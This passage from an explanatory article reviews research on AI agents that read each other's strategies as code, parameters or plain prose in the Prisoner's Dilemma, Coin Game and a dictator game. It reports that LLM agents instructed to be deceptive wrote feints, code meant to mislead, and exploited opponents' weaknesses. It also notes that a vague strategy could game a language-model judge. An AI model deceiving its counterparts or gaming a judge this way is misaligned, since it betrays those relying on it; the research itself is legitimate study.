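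Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximizing agents all did best when paired with a cooperative agent. Deceptive and payoff-maximizing agents exploited cooperative ones to some extent, but deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the programs. In its classifications, deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's earlier program, and they were the only ones to make much use of feints, code written mainly to mislead. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses.

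The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many agents settled on versions of tit for tat. The agents themselves still responded to each other, as only 9.9 per cent of programs in the later stages showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

Reading code was free, so a fee can't explain why the programs stopped doing it. In a repeated game, a program can learn what it needs from its opponent's last move, and tit for tat does well without reading any code. The programs might also have stopped because it is hard to write one that interprets another reliably. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game avoided this problem with a program that assumed its opponent would reply greedily and chose the best move on that assumption.

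Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which types of agent would last. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Each type is a set of instructions, and the programs written under it kept changing, so the result is better evidence about how to instruct an agent than about which program is best.

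No type was instructed to cooperate unconditionally, so the evolutionary analysis couldn't show whether such agents would spread among the others. The programs that did well with little or no code inspection were versions of tit for tat, which still punish defectors. Charging for inspection would probably have made little difference to the later programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they had mostly stopped inspecting. In a one-shot game, they would have had no earlier moves to use instead of code.

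### Reading parameters instead of code

Modern AI systems consist mostly of numerical parameters, which are harder to interpret than a short Python program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents trained by trial and error could see inside each other but did not reach cooperative equilibria. The model by Todorov and colleagues, in which each player picks a number, suggests one reason. Raising your number makes both you and the other player cooperate more. When both are equally likely to cooperate, the other player's increase is γ times yours.

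Suppose both players cooperate half the time under the standard payoffs. A small increase in your own chance of cooperating costs you 1.5 times the increase, while the same increase in the other player's chance brings you 3.5 times as much. Raising your number therefore pays if

3.5γ > 1.5,

which gives the earlier threshold of 3/7.

If both players already cooperate almost all the time, the condition becomes 3γ > 2, so γ must be above 2/3. When γ is between 3/7 and 2/3, selfish learners start moving toward cooperation but have no incentive to reach full cooperation. Todorov and colleagues don't give the 2/3 figure, but they warn that their threshold describes only early learning and that the end point needs a separate test.

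Players that had to learn how strongly to respond to each other often failed to reach cooperation when γ started at zero, but they reached high payoffs when it started at 1.5. The learners could have represented a cooperative response but didn't reliably find one, probably because a player gains nothing by cooperating more with a partner that doesn't yet respond. The failures didn't come from misreading, since the model gives every player correct information about the other's parameters, or from players deciding that checking was too expensive.

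Reading is free in this model, and players in the basic version can't opt out. Players therefore can't free-ride on inspection by others, and the model can't show how a fee for reading would affect cooperation.

### Strategies in plain English

In the Open Strategy Dictator Game (November 2025), players write their strategies in ordinary prose. One of the two players, the dictator, divides 60 units between them. A language model reads both strategies and works out the division the dictator's strategy implies. Whoever runs the model pays for this reading, and the cost isn't deducted from the players' scores.

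In one example match, the dictator's strategy was to split equally with conditional cooperators and keep everything otherwise. The recipient's strategy was harsher and gave nothing to selfish players or to "overly generous" players who would share with selfish ones. To apply the dictator's strategy, the model had to predict whether the recipient would share with the dictator, which depended on how the recipient would judge the dictator. Two programs that made this prediction by running each other might never stop. The model instead compared the texts, predicted that the recipient would probably regard the dictator as cooperative, and awarded each player 30. It treated the differences between the two strategies as minor, whereas an exact-match program would have defected.

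Both strategies largely exclude unconditional cooperators. The harsher one does so explicitly. The other defines a conditional cooperator as someone who doesn't share with people who wouldn't reciprocate, which rules out anyone who shares unconditionally. However, it also instructs the model to give plausible but ambiguous strategies the benefit of the doubt. A player could exploit this by writing a strategy that sounds cooperative and is vague about when it shares, though whether this worked would depend on how well the model read it.

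The match shows that a language model can apply conditional strategies written in prose, but a single match can't show which strategy does best. The game may also be a poor test of whether the gains from cooperation can cover a fee for inspection, because sharing creates no surplus. If each player takes one turn as dictator and the points are added up, two players who split equally get 60 each, and so do two players who keep everything. If a player had to pay even a small fee to have the other's strategy read, two conditional cooperators would end up worse off than two selfish players.
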